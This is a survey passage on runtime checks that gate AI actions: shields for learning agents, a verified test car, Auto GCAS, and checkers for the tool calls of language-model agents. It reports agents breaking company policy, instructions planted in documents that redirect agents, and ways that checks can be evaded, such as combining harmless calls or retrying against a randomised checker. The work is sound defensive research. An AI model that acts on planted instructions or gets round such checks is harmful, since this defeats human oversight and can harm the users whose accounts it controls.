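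*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes *proof-carrying output* for decisions that have to follow published rules. An authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can check, relating an input x to an output y. For a tax return, x could be the signed documents and y the tax due. The AI system returns y with a formal proof that φ(x, y) = 1, meaning that y follows from x under the rule. Before acting on the answer, the user checks the proof and records a cryptographic commitment to it in a ledger that nobody can alter. An auditor can then confirm what the user relied on and when. The proof doesn't show that the documents are genuine or that the rule is a good one, and the method can't handle free-form text.

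The proof itself may be long or contain private data. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, suggests replacing it with a short cryptographic certificate. The first step is to translate the rule into a polynomial that equals zero exactly when the rule is satisfied. An equation t = u becomes (t − u)², AND becomes addition, and OR becomes multiplication. Suppose an AI agent may pay an invoice only if the total matches the sum of the items and at least one of two managers has approved it. With p and q equal to 1 for approval and 0 otherwise, the condition is

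(total − sum)² + (p − 1)²·(q − 1)² = 0

If the total is correct but neither manager has approved, the left-hand side is 1 and the payment fails. A cryptographic proof system can show that the value is zero without revealing the invoice or making the verifier repeat the calculation. The proof depends on cryptographic assumptions and has a very small probability of error.

Gabbay also distinguishes between checking that an action is acceptable and checking that it carries evidence of being acceptable. In one of his examples, the certificate for a power of 2 has to list each multiplication. A certificate that states 2² = 4 but omits the step 2¹ = 2 fails, even though 2² = 4 is true. Similarly, a checker that relies on supplied evidence will reject a safe action if its certificate is missing or faulty. A checker that works everything out itself doesn't depend on the proposer's skill at writing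 proofs, but it must finish the whole search within the control period.

### The gatekeeper

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) combines several of these ideas in a plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). A *gatekeeper* would stand between a powerful AI system and the world and let the system operate only within agreed limits. AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, then search for proofs. In the programme's revised plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the search is left to AI while the checker stays small and trusted.

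A typical certificate would state that if one condition holds now, the probability that a second condition will hold later is within a certain range. For a power grid, it might show that if the frequency is within 0.1 hertz of normal now, the chance that it will be more than 0.5 hertz off in an hour is at most one in a million. Dalrymple's plan allows many kinds of evidence for such claims, including barrier functions and records of a branch-and-bound search.

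The gatekeeper could use these certificates to answer either question. Much of the 2024 plan is about training a policy that is easy to verify and then certifying it for a limited period, with a backup policy in case verification fails. Certifying the whole policy requires a proof about the network's weights, so the hardness results for neural networks apply. But the plan also includes verifying a given action or plan, and running a verifier inside the system while it operates. Dalrymple considers this second approach particularly useful when checking every case in advance would take exponential time. He also suggests using the verifier as a shield during training, so that the policy learns without trying actions the verifier would reject.

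## What have action checks achieved in tests and in service?

The US Air Force credits an automatic check with saving at least 11 fighter aircraft. In tests, action checks have stopped a car with a deliberately bad planner from hitting obstacles and sharply reduced how often language-model agents break rules. Some of these results come with a proof, which always relies on assumptions about the world, while others are only records of what happened.

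### Shields for agents that learn

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, so the policy is likely to take unsafe actions during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) tested shields in four simulated settings: robots on a grid, a car driving round a block, a water tank and the Atari submarine game Seaquest.

In Seaquest, the policy was a deep network whose only input was the screen's pixels. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen but no rescued divers. The shield used only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers, which it read from the game's simulator. The shielded agent never broke either rule and scored about as well as the unshielded one. In the car simulation, the shield's only information was which sides of the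 car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

The shields for the grids, the car and the tank each took about two seconds or less to compute. The shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones and usually learned faster. On one grid, though, the robot found the best route only when it proposed three actions in order of preference and received no penalty for being corrected. The shield then picked the first safe action of the three.

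Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that their shields enforce the specification, provided that the shield's model of the environment includes everything the environment might do. The model can be very rough, but if something happens that it rules out, the shield stops restricting the agent and allows every action.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reviews 47 papers on methods of this kind and compares three ways to handle unsafe actions. The checker can replace an unsafe action with a random safe one, replace it with the closest safe one, or let the policy choose only among safe actions. The main test used a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Five learning algorithms each trained ten times with each suitable method.

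No protected drone left the safe set, while the unprotected ones kept leaving it even after training had converged. Random replacement needed the fewest corrections and had the highest average reward. Penalising the policy for each correction raised the reward further, above the average for unprotected drones. This differs from the grid result, so whether penalties help probably depends on the task.

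The perfect safety record adds little to the proof, because the simulator drew its disturbances from the same bounded set that the proof assumes. A real gust of wind can fall outside that set. Tests on real machines are less common, though the review mentions one in which Kochdumper and colleagues checked the actions of a small race car.

### A car with a deliberately bad planner

Some of the most detailed evidence from a real vehicle comes from Munich. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, equipped a BMW 7-series car with a checker and carried out 127 driving experiments. (Research on such checks had already reached real vehicles by 2014, when Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, reported test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.)

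The checker computes every place that other road users could reach without breaking traffic rules. It then looks for the last moment at which the car could leave its planned path and still get to safety, and computes an emergency manoeuvre starting then. The car may follow the plan only up to that point. As in the black-box Simplex architecture, the car falls back on its last verified plan if the checker can't find a new one.

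In one experiment, Pek and Althoff used a planner that aimed for random speeds and swerved from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 metres per second towards a foam dummy vehicle before the emergency manoeuvre took over and stopped it directly in front of the dummy. In another, the car swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated car that had cut in and braked, and in a third it swerved into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian. Verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds in these three scenarios.

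The car remained safe in all 127 experiments. If these had been a random sample of dangerous situations, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the checker fails in fewer than 2.3 per cent of such situations. The case for the car's safety therefore rests mostly on the proof, which assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view and that other road users obey the law. The experiments also assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second, so the guarantee might not hold if somebody ran across the road.

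Pek and Althoff also tested how often the checker would intervene in ordinary traffic. They recorded four drives by a human driver on a 17-kilometre route to Munich in afternoon traffic, then ran the checker on the recordings. Predicting the traffic and planning the emergency manoeuvre took about 36 milliseconds on average. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64 per cent) failed.

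They judged 47 of these 101 interventions to be justified. In 26 cases the driver was too close to the car ahead, in 18 the sensor data were too uncertain, and in 3 a pedestrian suddenly stepped into the road. Of the 54 unjustified interventions, 33 occurred because the checker didn't account for right-of-way rules, and 14 because the optimisation software failed, probably through numerical errors. The other 7 came from one incident in which a car ahead turned into an unmapped parking area.

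The drives lasted 23 minutes on average, so a failure rate of 1.64 per cent still means several interventions a minute, although many probably belonged to the same incident. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent. These are estimates, because the emergency manoeuvres never took place and a real intervention would have changed the traffic that followed.

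Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, tested the approach in simulations of critical city scenarios recorded in real traffic. The simulated car carried out only safe manoeuvres, even when its planner was unaware of other road users. Althoff says in the Technical University of Munich's *The accident preventers* (2020) that the checker did not make the car drive any worse in these simulations. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues call their guarantee "legal safety" because it means that the car never causes an accident, though it may still be involved in one.

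*SanDRA* (2025) applies similar checks to a language model that makes driving decisions. The verifier goes through possible actions until it finds one that it can prove safe, and it computes an emergency plan in parallel. It rules out collisions for every movement that its model of other vehicles allows, but it checks most traffic rules against only the most likely movements, so the car may break a rule if another driver does something unexpected.

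### Saving pilots from flying into the ground

Auto GCAS, the ground-collision system mentioned earlier, protects aircraft from an unverified controller, in this case the human pilot. It runs in the background and needs no action from the pilot, who can override it, according to Defence Blog.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. The counts probably differ because they were made at different times.

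According to the laboratory, 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities occur when pilots fly into the ground, and Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. On these figures, it could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 fatalities.

This is strong evidence that an action check can work for years outside the laboratory, but it is not a proof. Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is most convincing when the pilot could not have reacted. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes such a case, in which a trainee lost consciousness from high g-forces. A count of saves also doesn't show how often the system intervened unnecessarily. The system addresses only one danger, and using a stored map of the terrain is much simpler than predicting what other drivers will do.

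### Checking the tool calls of language models

A language-model agent acts through *tool calls*, which are structured commands such as cancelling a reservation or sending a payment. A checker can compare each call with formal rules before any software carries it out. The checker doesn't have to predict physical motion, and if a call breaks a rule, the fallback can often be to do nothing.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker called Agent-C. It records all calls so far and uses a logic solver to determine whether adding the proposed call would break a rule. If it would, the language model has to generate a different call. If the model runs out of attempts, the system issues a call that changes nothing.

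For example, one retailer's policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, although its instructions contained the rule. With Agent-C in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, in which another language model plays the customer. With Agent-C, every agent followed the encoded rules in every task. The table shows how often agents followed the rules without it, and how many tasks they completed without breaking a rule.

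| Agent and tasks | Followed the rules, unchecked | Completed within the rules, unchecked | Completed within the rules, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

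In a further 17 retail tasks, the customer tried to get the agent to do something harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 29 per cent of cases without the checker and in none with it. Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds per ordinary task on average with the checks, compared with 333 seconds without them.

Kamath and colleagues proved that if the record has obeyed the rules so far, it will still obey them after any call that Agent-C allows. The perfect compliance follows from this theorem, so the experiments mainly test whether the software works as designed and how it affects the agents' success.

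The theorem applies to the rules as encoded, which may not quite match what the policy means. For example, the refund formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, though other software may.

### Measuring violations with separate rules

The system in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, then checks every tool call against them. A check takes about 3 microseconds on average, however large the agent is. Yu, Kim and Choi counted violations with a separate set of rules they wrote by hand, because a test that used the enforced rules couldn't reveal a missing or badly written one.

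The tests used a newer version of the same benchmark and two agents, Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. Llama has about a million times as many parameters as the vision transformers in the network verification competition. In the table, a change is any call that alters the company's database, such as a cancellation. Each cell gives the figure without the checks, then with them.

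| Agent and tasks | Changes that broke a rule | Changes per conversation | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, airline | 66.3% → 2.6% | 1.41 → 0.46 | 39.2% → 47.6% | 32.4% → 47.6% |
| Gemma, retail | 30.8% → 6.9% | 1.34 → 1.28 | 52.4% → 50.2% | 41.0% → 47.8% |
| Llama, airline | 86.9% → 7.1% | 1.65 → 0.11 | 22.8% → 46.8% | 18.4% → 46.8% |

The size of the reduction depends partly on how one interprets the confirmation rule. Both companies require the customer to confirm changes, but an agent may ask once and then make several changes. If one "yes" covers them all, Gemma's violation rates without the checks fall to 36.8 per cent for the airline and 13.6 per cent for retail. The checks still lower these rates to 2.6 and 5.3 per cent, but they barely increase the number of retail tasks completed without a violation.

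The airline figures also reflect how often the agents acted. The checker refused 226 of Gemma's calls and let 116 changes through. With the checks, Llama made only 28 changes in 250 conversations but completed 117 tasks, so it completed at least 89 without changing anything. Many of these tasks therefore seem to count as completed if the agent leaves the database alone. The retail result is better evidence that checks can prevent violations without making an agent passive, because Gemma made almost as many changes with the checks as without them.

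Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 broke two parts of the policy for which the system had produced no rule. The checker also refused some cabin upgrades that the airline's policy allows. The hand-written rules contained the same error, so Yu and colleagues found it only by having another language model review the refusals and comparing its verdicts with the policy and the recorded conversations.

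Rules written by a language model also need checking. When Yu and colleagues turned off their automatic tests of the rules, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. One retail rule blocked every action until the customer had logged in, including the calls needed to log in. Kamath and colleagues, however, found that the rules Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for their retail tasks worked as well as hand-written ones, though they tested this with only one small agent.

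Checks can raise completion rates partly because, as *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out, a forbidden change can silently corrupt the database and make the task impossible to finish. Yu and colleagues report that the paper's four simple hand-written checks raised GPT-4o mini's completion rate on airline tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. Agents also usually avoid repeating a mistake after a checker blocks a call. In *AgentLTL* (2026), they repeated it after a warning in 0.16 to 4.08 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of rule. But recovering took about six more tool calls for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ten for Gemma.

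### Instructions hidden in documents

An attacker can plant instructions in the emails or bills that an agent reads. Yu and colleagues tested action checks against such attacks, using banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. One of their three rules allows payments only to people the user has named or paid before. The attacker succeeded in 46.5 per cent of 288 trials without the checks and never succeeded with them, although the language model, Gemma, still tried to carry out the attacker's instructions in 122 trials.

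This observed result depends on what counts as success. In 8 of the 288 trials, the planted instructions still led the agent to pay someone the user had paid before, a payment the rules permit. AgentDojo also has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one and revised it after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks.

Without any attack, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent, though this could be chance because there were only 16 different tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the checker blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. In another part of AgentDojo, the completion rate fell by up to 76 percentage points, because ordinary tasks there often require the agent to act on something it has just read.

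Attackers can also combine calls that are harmless on their own. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that such attacks succeed more than 90 per cent of the time on the STAC benchmark. It tests rules about sequences of calls on recorded runs, and concludes that these rules need reliable records of where each piece of data came from. Kamath and colleagues had success with sequence rules they wrote for a particular company. More general rules are less precise. Those in the STAC study raised an alarm in 29.3 per cent of harmless runs, according to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026).

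*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, observes that run-time checks on language-model agents guarantee safety for only one step or a short period. The checks on the BMW guarantee safety indefinitely, because every approved plan ends in a state where the car can stay safe, such as parked at the roadside. A shop's database has no obvious equivalent of such a state.

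## Which costs remain when only actions are checked?

Checking single actions removes the need to analyze the policy's neurons. In a benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a network predicts how to run a power grid, and a second component calculates how much each prediction violates the grid's limits, such as the maximum flow on a line. A tool that verifies the network has to bound these violations for a range of electricity demands, whereas an operator can check one prediction by running the second component once.

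The other costs come from the world the policy acts in, so leaving the policy out of the proof does not automatically remove them.

### Dead ends

An action can be safe now and still lead to a state with no safe actions left. Suppose a drone leaves its base with 10 units of charge and uses one unit per minute. Each minute it can fly a kilometre out, fly a kilometre back or hover. The specification is that the drone never runs out of charge away from the base.

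After flying outwards for five minutes, the drone is 5 kilometres away with 5 units left, just enough to return. A sixth minute outwards leaves it 6 kilometres away with 4 units, so it can no longer get home. A checker that tests only the next state would allow this, and would let the drone keep flying outwards until the ninth minute, because the drone would still have one unit left.

The checker should therefore accept an action only if the charge left, in units, is at least the distance to the base in kilometres. The states that meet this condition form the safe invariant set. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (Bloem, Egly and colleagues, 2016) presents the textbook way to compute such a set, the deletion procedure that builds a shield. For the drone, the first round deletes states with 1 unit left and more than 1 kilometre to go. The fourth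 round deletes the state with 4 units left and 6 kilometres to go.

Once the set is known, avoiding dead ends adds almost no computation to each check. For language-model agents, though, often no such set exists. An agent rebooking a flight may cancel the old ticket, as the rules permit, and then find that the new flight has sold out. Booking the new flight first would avoid this, but someone has to foresee the problem and write a rule requiring that order.

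### Computing the safe set

Theorists describe the search for a safe set as a *safety game*. The system chooses actions, an opponent chooses disturbances, and the system loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. The largest safe invariant set consists of the states from which the system can avoid losing whatever disturbances the opponent chooses.

If the game comes as an explicit list of states and moves, a computer can solve it in time proportional to the length of the list. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes the standard algorithm. After deleting a state, the algorithm reconsiders only the states with a move into it, so it handles each move at most once.

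But engineers usually start from a circuit or a program, and the list can be exponentially longer than either. Bloem and colleagues point out that the problem is then EXPTIME-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. *Synthesis in Distributed Environments* (2017) proves the same for Petri nets with one controlled component and any number of uncontrolled ones. The hardness proof starts from a game in which two players take turns changing the truth values of variables, one at a time. With 40 variables, the game has about a trillion combinations of values.

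Verifying a fixed policy from an equally compact description is PSPACE-complete, like other model checking. Finding the largest safe set is therefore at least as hard in the worst case, and probably harder, because it means solving a game. A verifier with a fixed policy looks for a single run that ends badly, while solving the game requires finding a reply to everything the opponent might do. So a designer who leaves the policy unverified may face a harder problem in the worst case, but has to solve it only once, and the resulting set works for every policy.

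The solution may also be too large to store. Fearnley and colleagues studied controllers built automatically from a specification. They proved that every specification with a correct controller also has a small correct one if and only if PSPACE equals EXPTIME. Most theorists doubt that these classes are equal.

With continuous states, there may be no algorithm. In *Minkowski games* (2016), two players move a point through space, and one of them tries to keep it inside a given region. Determining who wins is undecidable, even if flat surfaces bound the region and the possible moves. The simpler problem of determining whether that player can succeed from every starting point in the region is coNP-complete.

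The usual way to avoid computing the largest safe set is to choose a simple fallback controller and a smaller set, then prove that the fallback always keeps the system inside that set. A single state and disturbance can disprove this, so the problem is in coNP if the set, the fallback and the world model all have short descriptions. For the braking car, the proof took a few lines of algebra. The drawback is that the checker refuses harmless actions that lead outside the smaller set.

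Many systems also have a natural order that makes the set easier to find and store. More charge never makes the drone less safe, so a designer can record the smallest sufficient charge for each distance instead of listing every safe combination. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer, 2014) shows how to use such relations between states to solve games faster and describe the winning strategies more briefly. Its applications include scheduling computer tasks on several processors.

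### When a neural network describes the set

For systems without a convenient formula, engineers often train a neural network to represent the safe set. The network may be a control barrier function h, as described earlier, or a *Lyapunov function* V, which falls at every step until the system reaches its target. If V always falls and starts below some number c, it stays below c, so the states with V below c form an invariant set.

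A trained network may lack the required properties, so it still has to be verified. This is the harder, global form of network verification because the proof has to cover every state in the set.

The networks in the VNN-COMP competition's benchmarks of this kind are tiny. Those in cersyve, the safety-certificate benchmark mentioned earlier, have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and cover nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network already includes the system's motion and a particular control policy, so a proof shows that this policy keeps the system in the set. That would qualify the policy as a fallback controller.

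The task in the LSNC-ReLU benchmark is to check whether a Lyapunov function is correct for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The benchmark's network has 275 parameters and six inputs. To avoid trigonometric functions, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore applies to the approximation, and holds for the original equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

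*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as the main computational bottleneck for neural barrier functions. Its tool divides the state space into regions and computes linear bounds in each, much as α,β-CROWN does. In continuous time, the proof concerns how fast the barrier function h changes as the system moves, so the tool must also bound the network's gradient. If the bounds in a region are too loose, the tool splits it in two.

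The method was tested on six problems, five of which used networks with two or three hidden layers of at most 64 neurons. The easiest and hardest problems both used two layers of 64 neurons, but the easiest took 1.7 seconds and required 1,432 regions, while the hardest took 36 minutes and required about 3 million, so the difficulty depended heavily on the physical system. The sixth problem used a much larger network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, and took less than two and a half minutes. dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear formulas that earlier methods relied on, took more than ten minutes on the easiest problem and ran out of time on two others.

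Far larger systems can be verified if they have the right structure. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) produced neural barrier certificates for a freeway with 1,000 sections in about nine minutes, and for a network of 13,659 oscillators based on a power grid model in about 13 minutes.

Their method requires a *monotone* system, which on the freeway means that extra cars now never lead to fewer cars later. The unsafe states must also be closed upwards, meaning that if one level of traffic is unsafe, any higher level is too. Simulating a few corners of a box of states is then enough to cover the whole box, because no state in the box can behave worse than the most crowded corner. For a population model with 100 variables, the method needed 107 simulated steps, while an earlier method based on dense sampling would have needed at least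 on the order of 2¹⁰⁰.

The number of simulated steps grows in proportion to the number of variables only if the number of boxes does not also grow. Many control problems also lack the required structure. A car that must stay in its lane can be too far left or too far right, so its unsafe states are not closed upwards. Alavi and colleagues note that one can embed any system in a larger monotone one, but the embedding may give looser bounds.

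In all these cases, the computation goes into verifying another network instead of the policy's. This can be a big improvement, because the second network's size depends on how complicated the safe set is. A barrier function with 4,000 parameters could in principle be used to check the actions of a policy with a trillion.

### Safe actions without short certificates

Even with a good safe set, it can be hard to show that an action keeps the system inside it. Suppose a grid operator wants to switch off a power line for repairs, and the specification requires that no combination of faults on 60 other lines then causes a blackout. A single combination that causes a blackout proves the action unsafe, but a proof that the action is safe has to cover all 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸.

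Some safe actions have short proofs of safety, for example when the remaining lines have plenty of spare capacity. But safe actions, like safe networks, cannot all have short proofs unless NP equals coNP.

A world model can encode any 3-SAT formula by letting the disturbances set the formula's variables and making the next state unsafe exactly when every clause is true. The proposed action is then safe exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If every safe action in every such world had a short certificate that a fast, sound checker would accept, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short, quickly checkable proof, and NP would equal coNP.

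If NP and coNP differ, a fast and sound checker for such worlds must refuse some safe actions, whatever certificates come with them. If the checker gets no certificates, this follows from the weaker assumption that P and NP differ. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can also disguise some harmful messages so that no efficient filter without certificates can distinguish them from harmless ones.

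The simpler version of *Minkowski games* has the same asymmetry. If the first player cannot stay in the region from every starting point, the opponent has a simple winning strategy from some starting point with a short description. When the first player can stay inside, similarly short evidence is not known to exist in every case.

The interactive proofs described earlier could avoid this limit in principle, but the proposer might have to do an infeasible amount of computation.

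This limit matters less for action checks than for network verification. If a verifier cannot determine whether a trained network is safe, its user has no safety guarantee. With action checks, the system needs only one certified action in each state. If the checker rejects an action, the policy can propose another, and the fallback controller always has an action that the designers have already proved safe.

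The argument also does not determine how often refusals occur. On the worst of the recorded drives in Munich, about 0.9 per cent of checks failed without good reason, and a lack of short certificates was not among the reported causes. The rate could be much higher in other systems, particularly if many faults can combine in complicated ways.

### Risks that add up

Some certificates only show that an action is unlikely to cause harm. If the i-th action has a risk of at most pᵢ, the probability that any of n actions causes harm is at most

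p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

A million actions with a bound of 10⁻⁹ each therefore have a combined bound of 10⁻³. A car that checks ten actions per second reaches a million in about 28 hours of driving. After a year of continuous operation, the combined bound is about 32 per cent. Keeping it at 10⁻³ for the year would require a bound of about 3 × 10⁻¹² per action, which is far too small to confirm by testing.

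Adding up the risk bounds for individual actions gives a valid bound on the total risk even if the risks are related, but the result can then be much too pessimistic. Suppose the only danger is a hidden brake defect that affects one car in a billion. Each check has to allow for that one-in-a-billion chance, so the combined bound for a million actions is one in a thousand. The real risk is one in a billion, because the defect is present for all of a car's actions or for none of them.

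One remedy is to certify longer periods. A single certificate for an hour-long plan replaces 36,000 certificates for a tenth of a second each, though it is harder to produce. The total risk still grows over time. The power grid certificate described earlier allowed a one-in-a-million chance of trouble per hour, which adds up to almost 0.9 per cent over a year.

Another remedy is to prove safety for every disturbance up to some limit, such as every gust below 20 metres per second. Within that limit, the guarantee holds for any number of actions. A stronger gust could still come, and the chance of one also grows with time, but engineers can estimate that chance from weather records without considering the policy.

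Refused proposals can matter too, because repeated attempts raise the chance that a randomised checker accepts a false certificate. If the checker accepts each false certificate with probability 10⁻⁹, a policy that submits a million of them has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of having at least one accepted. A designer who doesn't trust the policy should therefore limit the number of attempts.

Risk accumulates even when the whole policy is verified in advance, because any car has more chances to crash the longer it drives. Verifying the policy might give a tighter estimate of the total risk, since a probabilistic model checker can compute the risk of an entire run directly instead of adding up separate bounds.

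### Estimating the state

All these checks take the system's state as input, but the checker has only the sensors' estimate of that state. The braking car needed a gap of 35.3 metres to hold its speed at 20 metres per second. If its camera reports 36 metres when the true gap is 34, the checker lets the car hold its speed. The car could still stop in time if it braked at once, but a tenth of a second later it is too close to stop.

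If the camera is never wrong by more than 2 metres, the checker can add 2 metres to the distance it requires. More generally, it can require an action to be safe in every state consistent with the sensor readings. It then refuses more actions, but the car remains safe.

The hard part is proving that the error never exceeds 2 metres. Camera systems usually estimate distances with a neural network, and nobody can specify exactly which images show an obstacle 34 metres away. Several benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe therefore use a second network to generate the images. In one, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Another network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must show that the estimate stays close to the true distance when the five inputs vary within small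 ranges. A benchmark about an aircraft taxiing by camera works similarly. Such proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, and a real road may look different.

Benchmarks without a generator cover very small changes. One, for robots that recognise objects indoors, covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a version of the object detector YOLOv2 in which a much smaller network replaces the main part, and its images are 52 by 52 pixels. The verifier has to show that small changes to the image never make the detector lose the object completely.

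Dalrymple and colleagues suggest redundant sensors. If a camera system and a laser scanner each miss an obstacle at most once in 10,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both miss it at most once in 100 million. But failures often have a common cause. If thick fog blinds both sensors in one case in a million, the combined failure rate is at least a hundred times the calculated limit.

Verifying the whole policy would run into the same problem, since that proof must also link the camera images to the real world. Action checks can even add work in one respect, because a policy that steers directly from camera images doesn't have to output the distance to an obstacle, but the checker needs that distance. The Seaquest shield avoided this difficulty only because it could read such values from the game's simulator.

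### Several checkers at once

Actions that pass separate checks may be unsafe together. Suppose two charging stations share a transformer with a limit of 100 kilowatts and a current load of 60. Each station proposes to draw another 30. Each checker calculates a total of 90 and accepts the proposal, so the load rises to 120.

A contract between the stations would prevent this. If each station may add at most 20 kilowatts, the total cannot exceed 100, and each checker needs to monitor only its own station. But when only one station has a car to charge, its checker will block the extra 30 kilowatts even though they would be harmless.

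Alternatively, one checker could examine both proposals together. Adding two loads is trivial, but in most systems the checker also needs a safe set for the joint states, and each new component multiplies the number of those states. The problem is then, once again, how to compute the safe set.

Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games*, studied a formal version of this problem. They split a specification into parts and solved a smaller game for each part, using only the variables that affect it. If the system loses any small game from some state, it also loses the full game from there, but it may win every small game and still lose the full one. For example, a car with an obstacle ahead and a truck close behind may be able to avoid the obstacle by braking and the truck by not braking, but it cannot do both.

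The states that are safe in every small game therefore include all the states that are safe in the full game, and possibly some unsafe ones. Brenguier and colleagues start from these states and run the deletion procedure on the full game to remove the unsafe ones. On many benchmarks, this was faster than solving the full game from scratch.

Contracts between components are a form of the assume-guarantee reasoning used in model checking. They have the same weakness, which is that there may be no short contract that is both sufficient and possible to keep. They also work only if every party keeps to them. Traffic law is a contract of this kind, and the checker in the Munich car relied on other drivers to obey it.

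### What happens to each cost

In the table, "moved" means that the cost reappears in another part of the design, often in a form that is easier to handle.

| Cost | With action checks | Where it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing the policy's neurons | removed | nowhere, unless the policy also serves as the fallback |
| Actions that lead to dead ends | moved | in the computation of the safe set |
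| Covering every state the system may enter | moved | in the safe set, which is EXPTIME-complete to compute in full from a compact description |
| Verifying a neural network | moved if a network describes the safe set, otherwise removed | in a barrier or Lyapunov function that may be much smaller than the policy |
| Safe behaviour without a short proof | moved | in refusals of safe actions |
| Risks that add up over time | unchanged | in the number of actions and the length of operation |
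| Errors in the estimated state | unchanged | in the sensors and perception networks |
| Parts that are safe only separately | unchanged | in contracts or a joint safe set |

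## How costly are certificates to find and check, and is computation the bottleneck?

Designs that rely on certificates assume that checking a certificate takes much less computation than finding it. In the 2025 hardware competition, checking the answers took a small fraction of the time needed to find them. For neural networks, the gap can be much smaller because the certificates can be huge.

### Proofs from network verifiers

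Marabou, a complete verifier, can output a proof when it reports that a network is safe. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes this proof as a tree that records every split the verifier made. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that make the linear constraints add up to a contradiction.

For example, the earlier proof that Bollig's three-neuron network stays below 11 has one split and two branches. In the branch where the third neuron is active, the output N satisfies

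N ≤ 1.0011x₁ − 0.0791x₂ + 0.8417

Adding 1.0011 times the constraint x₁ ≤ 10 and 0.0791 times the constraint −x₂ ≤ 0 gives N ≤ 10.853, so N cannot be 11 or more. The checker does this sum and a similar one for the other branch, but it doesn't have to find the neuron to split on or the multipliers.

Such a checker is far simpler than a verifier, and its arithmetic is more stable because it never has to divide. If rounding leads the verifier to a wrong verdict, the check fails at the end of some branch and the user gets a warning. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that verifiers are usually too complex to be verified themselves, but one can write the checker in a functional programming language and prove it correct.

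A checker doesn't have to search for good splits, but it does have to visit every branch of the tree, so its work grows with the size of the tree. If every branch splits on the same 30 neurons, the tree has more than a billion branches. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing a whole proof can also take a lot of memory, even for a small network.

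*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) measures the effect of removing unnecessary parts from these proofs. Besides the branches, the proofs contain lemmas, which are bounds that the verifier derived along the way, such as "the second neuron never outputs more than 11.3". Trimming made the proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller on average and cut checking time by up to 88 per cent. Far fewer runs ran out of memory, but verification took 5 to 24 per cent longer. However, each further level of splits doubles the number of branches, so even an 82 per cent reduction offsets fewer than three such levels.

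### Witnesses for software

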